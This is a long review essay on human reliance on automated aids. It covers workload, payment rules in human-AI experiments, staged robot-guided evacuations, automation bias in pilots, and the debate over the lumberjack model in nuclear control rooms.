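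Workload can change both how accurate people are on their own and how often they copy an aid. Suppose someone working unaided is right 85 per cent of the time when they have nothing else to do and 65 per cent of the time while tracking a target. If they copy a 75 per cent reliable aid in 40 per cent of cases, their accuracy falls from 85 to 81 per cent without the tracking task and rises from 65 to 69 per cent with it. An experiment without a secondary task would make this aid look harmful, even though it would help someone who was busy.

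A busy person is also likely to copy the aid more. In the formula, each percentage point of reliability changes accuracy by c percentage points, so a larger c makes performance depend more on reliability, as Wickens and Dixon found. Direct evidence that workload increases use comes from an experiment by Riley, described in MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021). Use of an automated aid rose from 35 per cent under normal conditions to 50 per cent under high workload, and did not fall after the automation failed.

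People who choose well when to follow an aid can do better than the model allows. For example, someone who follows it only when they have no idea of the answer can benefit even if the aid is less accurate than they are overall. Participants often fail to choose this well, as the threshold of about 75 per cent reliability shows. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid that falls below that level, even if they would perform better by ignoring it.

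Following a poor aid may be sensible if it frees enough attention for something more important. This would count as misuse under a threshold based only on the aided task. Such a threshold also applies only to aids whose reliability is the share of their outputs that are correct. In the battery experiments, reliability was the share of faults the automation fixed, and the researchers programmed no false alarms. Automation that fixed 56.25 per cent of faults left participants with less to do than they would have had with no automation, so it was not "below the threshold" in the same sense.

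### Aviators who could choose

In the experiments on complacency, the researchers decided which task to automate. Ranes and colleagues instead let 17 Army aviators automate any task at any time, and the system prompted the aviators to use automation when their performance dropped. This version of the battery also added a fourth task, radio communications. The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours, and each completed four trials of about five minutes.

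The aviators switched on the automation for fuel management unprompted in 59 of their 68 trials, and for tracking in 51. They did so for communications in only 25 trials and for monitoring in 24. They mostly automated the two tasks that the earlier researchers had made people do by hand, and were least likely to automate monitoring, the task those researchers had automated. This suggests that people who choose which tasks to automate may seldom end up in the situation that produced complacency, though it doesn't make the earlier results wrong.

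The aviators who said beforehand that they tended to trust automation gave higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither this tendency nor the ratings predicted how much they used the automation.

The automation's reliability did not affect the aviators' use of it. It was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both levels as good enough. The aviators may also have had too little time to notice the difference, since each trial was half as long as a block in the earlier experiments.

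Acceptance did vary with how busy the aviators felt. Their workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted a prompt and 16 when they did not. Scores were also better when the aviators used the automation more, by about one point for every additional 10 per cent of the time it was on. Workload ratings did not fall with use, perhaps because the aviators kept watching the tasks they had handed over. An experimenter who used the scores to measure spare attention would conclude that automation had relieved the aviators, and one who relied on the ratings would conclude that it hadn't. Neither result is firm evidence of cause and effect, because the aviators chose when to use the automation.

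### What a second task leaves unrealistic

The tasks often have little to do with each other. Riley's undergraduates sorted characters into letters and numbers while moving a marker back to its target. The battery's tasks resemble flying, but they are independent of each other. In flight, a failing fuel pump may eventually affect how the aircraft handles, so a pilot who misses it on a gauge may get another clue from the controls. In the 1992 experiment, participants had only one way to notice a fault, and a missed fault reset itself after ten seconds without causing further trouble.

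Experimenters also decide how much each task matters. Schuler and Yang set these priorities through points, and the 1992 experimenters set them through instructions. Pilots learn priorities in training and revise them as a flight goes on. A participant who attends less to the gauges to protect the tracking score may be following the experimenter's priorities correctly, but may have quite different priorities at work.

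The load in most of these experiments is steady, whereas at work a quiet hour may end with a few very busy minutes. Ranes and colleagues varied the difficulty within each trial, but the order of easy and hard periods did not affect how much aviators used the automation. Even when a task stays the same, its load falls as people get better at it. In the other experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, automating the tracking at first helped people monitor the gauges more accurately, but the benefit faded with practice. By the later blocks, tracking by hand apparently took little attention away from the gauges. An hour-long task chosen to keep workload high may therefore do so for much less than an hour.

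Participants in experiments usually work alone, whereas a pilot often has a colleague who can take over the radio or notice a gauge. The colleague reduces the pilot's workload and may catch a failure that the pilot misses. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a colleague is not a complete safeguard.

Finally, participants usually cannot postpone anything. A pilot can ask a controller to wait, and a radiologist can leave a difficult scan until after a phone call. In the battery, the target drifts and the pumps fail on schedule whatever the participant is doing, so every extra look at the gauges takes attention away from another task. Checking an aid therefore probably interferes with other tasks more than it does in jobs where people can rearrange their work.

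Handing work over is easier to study because an experimenter can give the choice to some participants and not others. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 Army aviators use the battery with automation that responded to their estimated workload. In some sessions the aviators decided whether to hand a task over, and in others the system took it. When they had the choice, they relied on the automation more appropriately, spent less time watching tasks it was already doing, and understood the situation better as control passed between them and the system. An experiment that assigns tasks to the automation in advance, as the complacency experiments did, may therefore misjudge how pilots would watch automation they had chosen to switch on.

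## Can an experiment reproduce real stakes?

An aviator who hands over the wrong task to automation in a desktop simulation gets a worse score, but the same mistake in a helicopter could kill people. This difference matters to the theory as well as to the results, because Lee and See's definition of trust applies only when a person stands to lose something by being wrong.

A 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues supports the idea that trust shapes behaviour only when people have something to lose. They told some participants that the session would run longer, without extra pay, if they performed poorly. Trust accounted for the effect of the aid's errors on compliance only in that group. The threat was mild, but it was enough to change how trust and behaviour were related.

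Ethics limits how much further researchers can raise the stakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) explain in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that experimenters have to put people at risk while keeping the possible harm small, and that participants have to believe in the risk and care about what they might lose. Even the threat of losing money affects participants differently, since $10 means more to a destitute student than to somebody wealthy.

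Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that when the consequences are grave, people will make more effort and rely less on an automated aid, so that disuse replaces misuse as the main problem. They treat the person and the aid as a team, in which the person may slack off because the aid seems to share the responsibility. How hard the person works depends on whether effort will make a difference, how burdensome it is and how much the outcome matters.

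Their own experiments could not test this, because the students took part for course credit and cafeteria coupons. The coupons were worth 50 cents for each correct decision on ten slides, or $5 at most. A student who was wrong on 20 per cent of slides, using a detector that was wrong on 10 per cent, would have earned 50 cents less on average by insisting on their own answers. Most students did so anyway, so disuse of the detector was already common when the stakes were very low.

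### How a payment rule changes the best strategy

Paying for correct answers is the usual substitute for real consequences. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI. Researchers mentioned a bonus in 52 of them and only a basic payment in 41. They gave a purpose for the incentives in 36 papers, usually to make the experiment more realistic, but discussed how the incentives might have affected the results in only 12. They mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb.

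The payment rule deserves more attention than that, because it can determine whether relying on the AI is a mistake. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out when a rational participant would accept an AI's answer. Let h be the participant's chance of being right if they work out the answer themselves, and a the AI's chance of being right. The participant earns r for a right answer, loses p for a wrong one, and values the effort of working it out at e. They should accept the AI's answer if:

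a ≥ h − e/(r + p)

Because answering without the AI takes effort, a participant may do best to accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose the participant would be right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and avoiding the effort is worth half a penny to the participant. The table shows average earnings per question, after subtracting the cost of effort.

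| Payment rule | Accept the AI's answer | Work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, whatever the answers | 0p | −0.5p |
| 6p for a right answer | 4.5p | 4.3p |
| 6p for a right answer, minus 6p for a wrong one | 3.0p | 3.1p |
| 3p for a right answer, plus 3p if the participant worked it out | 2.25p | 4.3p |

Under the first two rules, the participant earns the most by accepting everything the AI suggests. A researcher would record this as over-reliance, but it is a sensible response to the pay. The penalty in the third rule makes independent work slightly more profitable. The fourth rule goes too far, because even an AI that is never wrong would earn the participant only 3p a question, less than they would earn by ignoring it.

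Holstein and colleagues tested similar rules on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving photographs on which the AI had low confidence. Everyone had the same photographs and AI, but the pay changed how they used its advice. The bonus for low-confidence photographs reduced over-reliance and improved overall performance, whereas the fixed 3p bonus encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of performance.

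The formula also suggests how Dzindolet's predicted shift could come about. As the reward grows, the effort term shrinks towards zero, so people have less reason to accept an inferior AI. This reduces misuse, but it produces disuse only if people overrate themselves. For example, someone might be right 80 per cent of the time but believe the figure is 88, while working with an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time. At 6p a question, saving effort leads them to accept the AI's answers, which is the better choice. At 60p the effort hardly matters, so they trust their own judgement and get fewer answers right.

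Actual bonuses have had mixed effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters without AI help were right 67.3 per cent of the time when offered no bonus for accuracy and 68.9 per cent when offered one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also did not significantly reduce over-reliance among raters who had AI help. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on trust. Holstein and colleagues note that performance pay improves online work only on tasks where extra effort helps. A null result is therefore hard to interpret, since raters who are already doing their best cannot respond to a bonus.

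Some behaviour does move in the direction Dzindolet and colleagues predicted. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. In a later experiment, which paid for each question, money made participants more willing to withhold judgement whether or not they had access to AI, but it improved correctness only when they had access.

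### What money leaves out

A penalty in an experiment is usually a deduction from a bonus. Kaur and colleagues describe a scheme that paid 5 cents for a right answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. Participants may dislike losing the 2 cents, but they normally still go home with more money than they arrived with, whereas an operator's mistake can end a career.

Experiments also tend to pay the same for every correct answer, while employers and courts may blame people more for some errors than for others. Suppose that on certain cases an operator is right 90 per cent of the time and the aid 80 per cent. Overruling the aid whenever they disagree would halve the operator's errors compared with always following it. But if the operator gets more than twice as much blame for an error made against the aid's advice as for one made by following it, following it is safer for the operator. An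 experiment with equal pay for every correct answer leaves out this reason for relying on an aid. It would also leave out a reason for checking the aid in a workplace where people get most of the blame for accepting the machine's mistakes.

Concerns about reputation and liability also last longer than the incentive of a bonus, which participants may collect within the hour. A doctor may worry for years about a complaint or about what colleagues think.

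Participants' errors in an experiment don't hurt anyone else. A nurse may double-check a dose because a patient could die, and no payment reproduces that motive. Kaur and colleagues warn that pay can replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive. A participant may then approach a simulated cancer diagnosis with the 6p in mind, not the harm a wrong diagnosis could do.

### Describing a danger

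Researchers can try to supply the missing consequences with a story. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) combined a story with money. Fifty-two online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. Participants in one group read that the disease was mild, and they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while those in the other group read that it was life-threatening, and they could earn £4.50.

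The group with higher stakes spent longer on each decision when they had the AI's help, as Johnson expected. But they were no more accurate, and they made more errors on the pictures the AI got wrong (a small to medium effect, r = .27). Trust ratings did not differ. Higher stakes therefore increased effort, as Dzindolet predicted, but they also increased misuse instead of reducing it.

The payment rule makes the higher-stakes group's deference to the AI more surprising. The smaller bonus began to shrink when accuracy fell below 75 per cent and reached zero at 60 per cent, while the larger one began to shrink below 90 per cent and reached zero at 75. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have been right 70 per cent of the time, earning about £1 of the smaller bonus but none of the larger. The higher-stakes group therefore had more reason to think for themselves. Perhaps they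 doubted they could reach 90 per cent alone. Johnson suggests that uncertainty under pressure led people to defer to the AI, possibly because deferring let them share the responsibility.

In Johnson's low-stakes group, people who took longer to decide were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the high-stakes group, that advantage disappeared but did not clearly reverse. The estimates therefore don't clearly support Johnson's further conclusion that, under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

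It is also unclear whether the life-threatening disease made the task feel more serious, because the median rating of the task's importance was 5, the highest possible, in both groups. The disease, the bonus and the accuracy target all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Describing danger to participants has also produced conflicting results in a simulated military task. Lyons and Stokes found that people choosing a convoy's route relied more on an automated map when the risk was higher. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust?*, gave 126 students a similar choice between a route implied by the map and one recommended by a human intelligence officer. Students who felt more at risk trusted the officer more, but they trusted the map no more or less. The findings may be compatible, because Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and measured reliance,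 whereas Pearson and colleagues used questionnaires to measure perceived risk and trust. Their students also made only one decision, in an online survey for course credit.

Robinette and colleagues compared money with described danger more directly. Online participants had to find the exit from a virtual building twice. Before each attempt, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first experiment, 106 people stood to lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the second, 129 people read that they would "survive" only if they got out within a minute. The robot either went straight to the exit or failed by taking a long detour or stopping in the wrong place.

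| | Bonus | "Survival" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot the first time | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after it had guided them well | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after it had failed | 70% | about 50% |
| Correlation between trusting and choosing it the second time | .42 | .75 |

Robinette and colleagues ran two experiments on trust in a robot, one using money to represent high risk and the other an imaginary emergency. After the robot failed, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments, but the share who chose to use it fell by a similar amount only in the imaginary emergency. Many who refused the robot at the outset said they did not want to put their lives in a machine's hands. The researchers concluded that money may be a flawed way to represent high risk.

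The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it is between two separate experiments, and the second also used a different robot, with waving arms and emergency signs. Still, an invented death seems to have influenced participants at least as much as the prospect of losing a dollar, even though it had no real consequences for them.

### Stress and virtual heights

Real emergencies are also stressful, and reading a paragraph about a dangerous disease probably isn't. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test and offered some participants money. In the group version of the test, people have five minutes to prepare before they speak in front of evaluators, according to PsyPost's *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive*. All of McGuire and Bernkopf's participants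 then tried to learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other, which alternated every ten rounds.

Money affected reliance more than stress did. Both changed how people relied on the more reliable partner but had little or no effect on how they relied on the less reliable one. People took longer to reject advice than to follow it, and stressed participants with money at stake were the slowest. The comparison is useful because it separates arousal from incentive, but the stress came from performing in front of judges, so checking the AI could not relieve it. During a system failure, a pilot's stress comes from the failure itself, and checking the system can relieve it.

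In virtual reality, the task itself can cause the fear. In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research*, participants worked at different virtual heights and could fall if they made a mistake. The experiment tested whether the method could create a sense of risk, and its effects were medium to large. Participants can take off the headset whenever they like, which keeps the procedure ethical but also reminds them that the drop is not real.

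### The robot in the smoke

In a staged emergency, participants don't have to imagine the danger. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a room, performing poorly on the way for half of them. Minutes later, artificial smoke and a fire alarm created an apparent emergency, and all 26 followed the robot's directions.

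In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the participants were mostly college students who did not know the purpose of the study. A robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a room. In some cases it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Participants then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway with smoke. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

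Further trials brought the total to 42 people. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of them followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must have been among the 16 people in the extra trials, which explored other kinds of failure. For some participants an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, and for others it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most still did not leave the way they had come in.

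The most alarming of these experiments produced the most reliance, which is nearly the opposite of what Dzindolet predicted. All 13 people who saw the robot perform poorly in the main experiment still followed it, but with so few participants, the true share who would refuse could be as high as about a quarter. People followed a robot again in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), which set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting participants. About 95 per cent accepted the robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit.

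People followed a failed robot through smoke, although many had abandoned one in the virtual building. The researchers suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The virtual setting probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust were much the same in virtual reality as in a physical building. The choices also differed. In the online experiments, people decided in advance whether they wanted a guide, after seeing it fail at the job they needed it for. In the smoke, the robot was already there and pointing, and its earlier mistake had been in finding a meeting room.

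### Being watched and guessing the purpose

Some participants may also not have believed in the fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which discusses the staged evacuation, acknowledges that a sham emergency is hard to make convincing because people know they are in an experiment. The staged emergency also has to satisfy an ethics board. Someone who suspected a test could reason that the university would not send them into danger and that the robot was obviously part of the study, so following it would be safe and cooperative. The same behavior from someone who believed in the fire would show the overtrust that worried the researchers.

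Demand characteristics are cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects. The instructions for the virtual emergency were an explicit cue of this kind, because they asked people to act as they would in a real emergency. Some of the agreement between trust and behaviour in that experiment may have come from people trying to play the part.

People in an experiment also have reasons to use an aid that they would not have at work. One is curiosity, which is unlikely to lead anyone to follow a robot through a real fire. In the bonus experiment, 20 people chose the robot again after it had failed but did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of them gave curiosity as the reason. In the imaginary emergency, curiosity explained 8 of 10 such choices.

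Knowing that they are in an experiment could make people check an automated aid more or less than they otherwise would. They may check more to look conscientious if they know that someone is recording their clicks. A warning that the aid is imperfect, such as Manzey and colleagues gave their students, may also suggest that the experiment is about catching its errors. Participants may check less if they assume that the experimenter built the aid and wants them to use it, or that nobody would give them a useless one. Operators also know that others may review their work, but their reviewers can discipline them, and they are usually used to being observed.

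Concealing the purpose reduces the guessing but often requires deception, which can weaken later studies. Johnson told participants that they could lose their bonus, then paid everyone the full £4.50 and explained the deception afterwards. Robinette and colleagues also paid everyone the full bonus in the first maze experiment. Paying everyone is fair to the participants, but many online workers take part in one study after another. Those who learn that they get the bonus anyway have little reason to worry about losing it in the next study.

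## Do the findings hold for trained operators in realistic simulators?

Researchers who cannot create real danger can still test people who face it at work, using simulators that resemble their equipment. If those people behave much as students do, much of the inexpensive laboratory research becomes more useful. Early work on automation bias allows a rough comparison because largely the same team tested both students and airline pilots.

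### Automation bias in students and pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer, in which they tracked a target while watching gauges for readings that needed a response. Half also had an aid that indicated when something needed attention and what to do about it. Unlike the gauges, which were always accurate, the aid was occasionally wrong.

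Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. Missing an event because the aid did not report it is called an omission error. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although other information contradicted it. This is called a commission error.

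Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, tested 25 airline pilots in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of an aircraft's systems. Several automated functions failed without warning, and the pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. They also received a false engine-fire message while the other engine indicators stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough to establish a fire.

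Afterwards, about two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Some students in the space-capsule experiment made a similar mistake. So professional training does not seem to prevent people from "seeing" what an aid has led them to expect.

The two error rates do not show whether pilots are more or less prone to automation bias than students, because the events were different. All the pilots flew with the automation, so nobody knows how many of the failures they would have caught without it. Shutting down the engine is also easier to defend than most commission errors, since an airliner can fly with one engine shut down but may not survive a fire. Still, the pilots' answers suggest they would have preferred to check first.

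Expertise did seem to change how people responded to being held accountable. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. A similar instruction made no significant difference to the pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data. Professionals may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them feel, in which case the instruction would have little effect on them.

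### The lumberjack model

Besides knowing that experts can make these errors, a designer needs to know how much of a job to automate. The "lumberjack" model, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, offers an answer. As the degree of automation rises, people should perform better and have less work to do when the automation works properly. But they also become less aware of what the system is doing, so they should perform worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 defence of the model by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of a surgeon with a navigation aid. A more automated aid should make the surgeon faster and more accurate when it works, but do more harm when it makes a mistake.

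The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014). Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task, along with either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on in the system. More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less strongly, lower workload, but also with worse performance after failures and poorer situation awareness. These harms seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

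The pattern is an average, and some experiments depart from it. In the space-capsule experiment, for instance, students accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often at every degree of automation. The meta-analysis also included few studies of real operators in complex settings. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this and say that few such data existed at the time.

### A test in a nuclear control room

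Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model on data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. Other researchers had run the experiment in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Its designers had not planned it as a test of the model.

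Reactor operators do much of their work by following procedures step by step. In the experiment, each crew worked through a procedure manually and with three versions of a computerized system that automated progressively more of it.

The scenario began with a test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that each relief valve had closed, but one stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step had not been met. The crew could solve the problem by closing a second valve on the same line. The researchers then added a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events made the faulty valve relevant again. Crews faced a different version of this scenario in each condition.

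| Measure | Prediction as automation increases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Improves | Not measured |
| Workload | Falls | No clear effect |
| Situation awareness | Worsens | Improved |
| Performance after the failure | Worsens | No clear effect |

The operators' own opinions were less favourable. In the slides from a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning report that operators said they had more difficulty carrying out the procedure as its automation increased. The effect was statistically clear. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless concluded that the experiment added to the evidence against applying the model to complex work, and advised designers to be cautious about predictions based on simple tasks.

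### The objections and the replies

Wickens and colleagues objected most fundamentally that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The model describes what happens when an aid fails, for example by becoming unavailable, recommending a wrong step or not reporting a critical condition. In this study, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system worked as designed. If a system helps with faults and does not itself fail, automating it further might well help people manage those faults.

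They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off the model predicts, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. This is fair, but an experiment could still test whether more automation reliably makes failures harder to handle, because that prediction does not depend on the one about routine work.

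Jamieson and Skraaning describe an earlier experiment that partly fills the gap, a first study of automated procedures run in a full-scope simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Routine performance was more efficient with automation, as the model predicts. Situation awareness, workload and performance during failures did not change. But the statistics imply only about six participants, mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. A study this small could easily miss a harmful effect.

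The improvement in situation awareness depended on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that this method mainly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

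Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for this kind of work, and that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. They added that the stuck valve had recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. They had developed the questionnaire as a cheaper replacement for an eye-tracking method whose scores correlated with an established test. That correlation supports the eye-tracking method but does not show that the questionnaire measures the same thing. The result is some evidence that automation did not distract operators from what mattered in the plant, but much weaker evidence that they knew what state the plant was in.

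It was the model's defenders who wanted to give more weight to the operators' questionnaire answers. Wickens and colleagues said the questions about being out of the loop came closest to the model's assumptions and that the answers supported the model. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators might have disliked the new system or been unfamiliar with it, and that researchers would have no reason to run experiments if they could take such opinions at face value. Both points seem reasonable. The ratings are good evidence that the automated procedures felt harder to work with, which a designer would want to know even if performance had not yet suffered.

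Finally, the experiment had only eight crews. Comparing eight crews under two conditions gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which would be a very large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original analysis may have been weak, and reported another that added data from two more scenarios. They put its statistical power at 94 per cent, and still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This makes a large effect less likely, but the 94 per cent figure depends on the effect size assumed, and the extra scenarios did not widen the range of crews.

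The design also made it hard to study surprise. Every crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four conditions, so the failure could surprise a crew only in its first scenario. With eight crews and four conditions, that leaves about two first encounters for each degree of automation. The researchers reply that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some failed to find it and others took a long time to apply it again. This addresses the concern that the task became too easy, but the later scenarios still can't show how crews respond to a first failure, where the lumberjack model predicts the most trouble.

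### What counts as an automation failure

Much of this argument depends on how automation failure is defined. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined it both too narrowly and too broadly. The narrow definition includes only faults in the aid itself, which would exclude several aviation accidents in which the automation worked as designed but had bad information. If any misunderstanding of automation counts, as in the broad definition, it is hard for researchers to know whether they are studying the same thing. The two authors propose a classification in between. The examples below come from a commentary by Mumaw and from Skraaning and Jamieson's response to it.

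| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function | Ice on the instruments leaves it without a reliable airspeed (Midwest Express 490) |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works, but its interaction with the rest of the system causes trouble | An automatic system hides the failure of a component (Air Transat 236) |
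| Breakdown in human–automation interaction | The design makes the automation's behaviour hard to understand or predict | The automation enters a mode that the pilots do not expect (Asiana 214) |
| Human or organizational slip | Somebody misuses or misunderstands the automation | The crew turn off an automatic function by accident (Eastern 401) |

The stuck valve looks like a systemic failure in this scheme, because it left a working procedure system unable to continue. Sebok and Wickens had themselves held in 2017 that any unexpected behaviour by automation could count as a failure. If the model covers all such events, the nuclear experiment is a more relevant test than its critics acknowledge.

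Even under a better label, these events differ in how visible they are. The crew can see when an automated procedure stops, but nothing draws attention to the error when an aid gives a wrong diagnosis in its usual format, as in the space-capsule experiment. The lumberjack model's explanation, that people lose track of what the automation is doing, seems to apply more strongly to wrong diagnoses. Experimenters should vary how visible a failure is.

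In one of fifteen commentaries on the article, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and could place 93 in the classification. Of these, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes, and only two involved systemic failures. Many used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take back control. The meta-analysis may therefore describe the effects of a few convenient kinds of failure, and so may the wider literature.

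Loft raised a related problem with experiments, including his own. Participants usually face a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the aid fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on circumstances, and operators learned when to expect failures. When failures are random, experienced operators can't use this kind of knowledge, which is one of the main benefits of experience.

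In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke argued for studying how a whole team responds to an automation failure. She describes an experiment by Demir and others in which three-member crews took photographs from a simulated drone. In some cases part of a display failed, and the two human participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. In others, a researcher playing an autonomous teammate made mistakes, such as misunderstanding a request. The participants then kept repeating the request, and many teams gave up and moved on to the next target. Some thought the mistake must be their own, because an artificial intelligence should know the task better than newcomers. An experienced crew might be less deferential, so the finding needs testing with professionals.

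Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that researchers need an agreed classification to make progress. For example, medical monitors may each meet their own standard yet together produce so many alarms that hospital staff stop responding. Calling this an "automation failure" draws attention to the devices and calling it a "human performance challenge" draws attention to the nurses, but neither label draws attention to whoever bought the monitors without testing them together. Chiou did think a list of such cases could help people test new systems before using them.

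Endsley continued the dispute over the nuclear experiment, objecting among other things that the crews had not had to do two tasks at once. This would matter because people miss more of an automated system's failures when they have competing work. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews did have competing work, because they had to watch for other problems while dealing with the valve, and the problems accumulated. They also argued that the lumberjack model makes universal predictions, so its defenders cannot answer a null result by suggesting that some further condition was missing. The defenders would have to produce evidence from realistic settings or change the model.

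In their final reply, Skraaning and Jamieson revised the classification but resisted calls to widen it to every social and organizational cause. A definition that covers every bad outcome would be hard to turn into an experiment. They also noted that none of the commentators had defended the automation failures typically used in laboratory experiments as representative of real ones. That agreement may be more useful than anything the two sides settled about the lumberjack model.

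### Where this leaves the lumberjack model

The nuclear experiment is evidence against treating the model as a general law of complex work, but it does not refute the model, because it did not include an aid that gave wrong instructions. A crew could handle a stuck valve equally well under every degree of automation and still follow an automated procedure into a wrong step. Control-room designers have to worry about both problems, but the nuclear study mostly addresses failures like the stuck valve, while the laboratory studies mostly address wrong instructions from an aid.

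Other realistic studies give the model little support, but many have similar weaknesses. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the degree of automation had no effect on any of six measures in Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers. They also describe an exploratory study from 2009 in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators supporting it when something failed. The researchers expected some crews to lose track of events, and searched performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs of this. They identified 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had scrutinized studies that supported the model more closely than those that contradicted it.

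Newer work also casts doubt on the promise that more automation reduces workload. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments from 2025 on simulated emergency procedures, comparing automation that acted only when the operator agreed with automation that acted unless the operator objected. The second form did not consistently reduce workload, and sometimes made people feel more rushed, especially on simpler tasks. It sped up responses in only some situations, and trust ratings did not differ overall between the two. Having to object in time may itself be a burden, which would explain why handing over more work did not always make the job easier.

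For now, designers have reason to test for the lumberjack pattern but not to assume it. Using laboratory results to predict how much harm an additional degree of automation will do in a control room seems particularly risky. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the model's application to complex work as an open question.

### Can students stand in for reactor operators?

Experiments with licensed crews are hard to run, so it would help to know when students can replace them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to judge whether operators can safely use new control rooms, investigated this with the University of Central Florida. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) describe in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* how they trained students to act as reactor operators. They removed many of the controls from the simulated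 panels, gave the rest simpler names and required students to score 80 per cent in training. Only one student failed to qualify.

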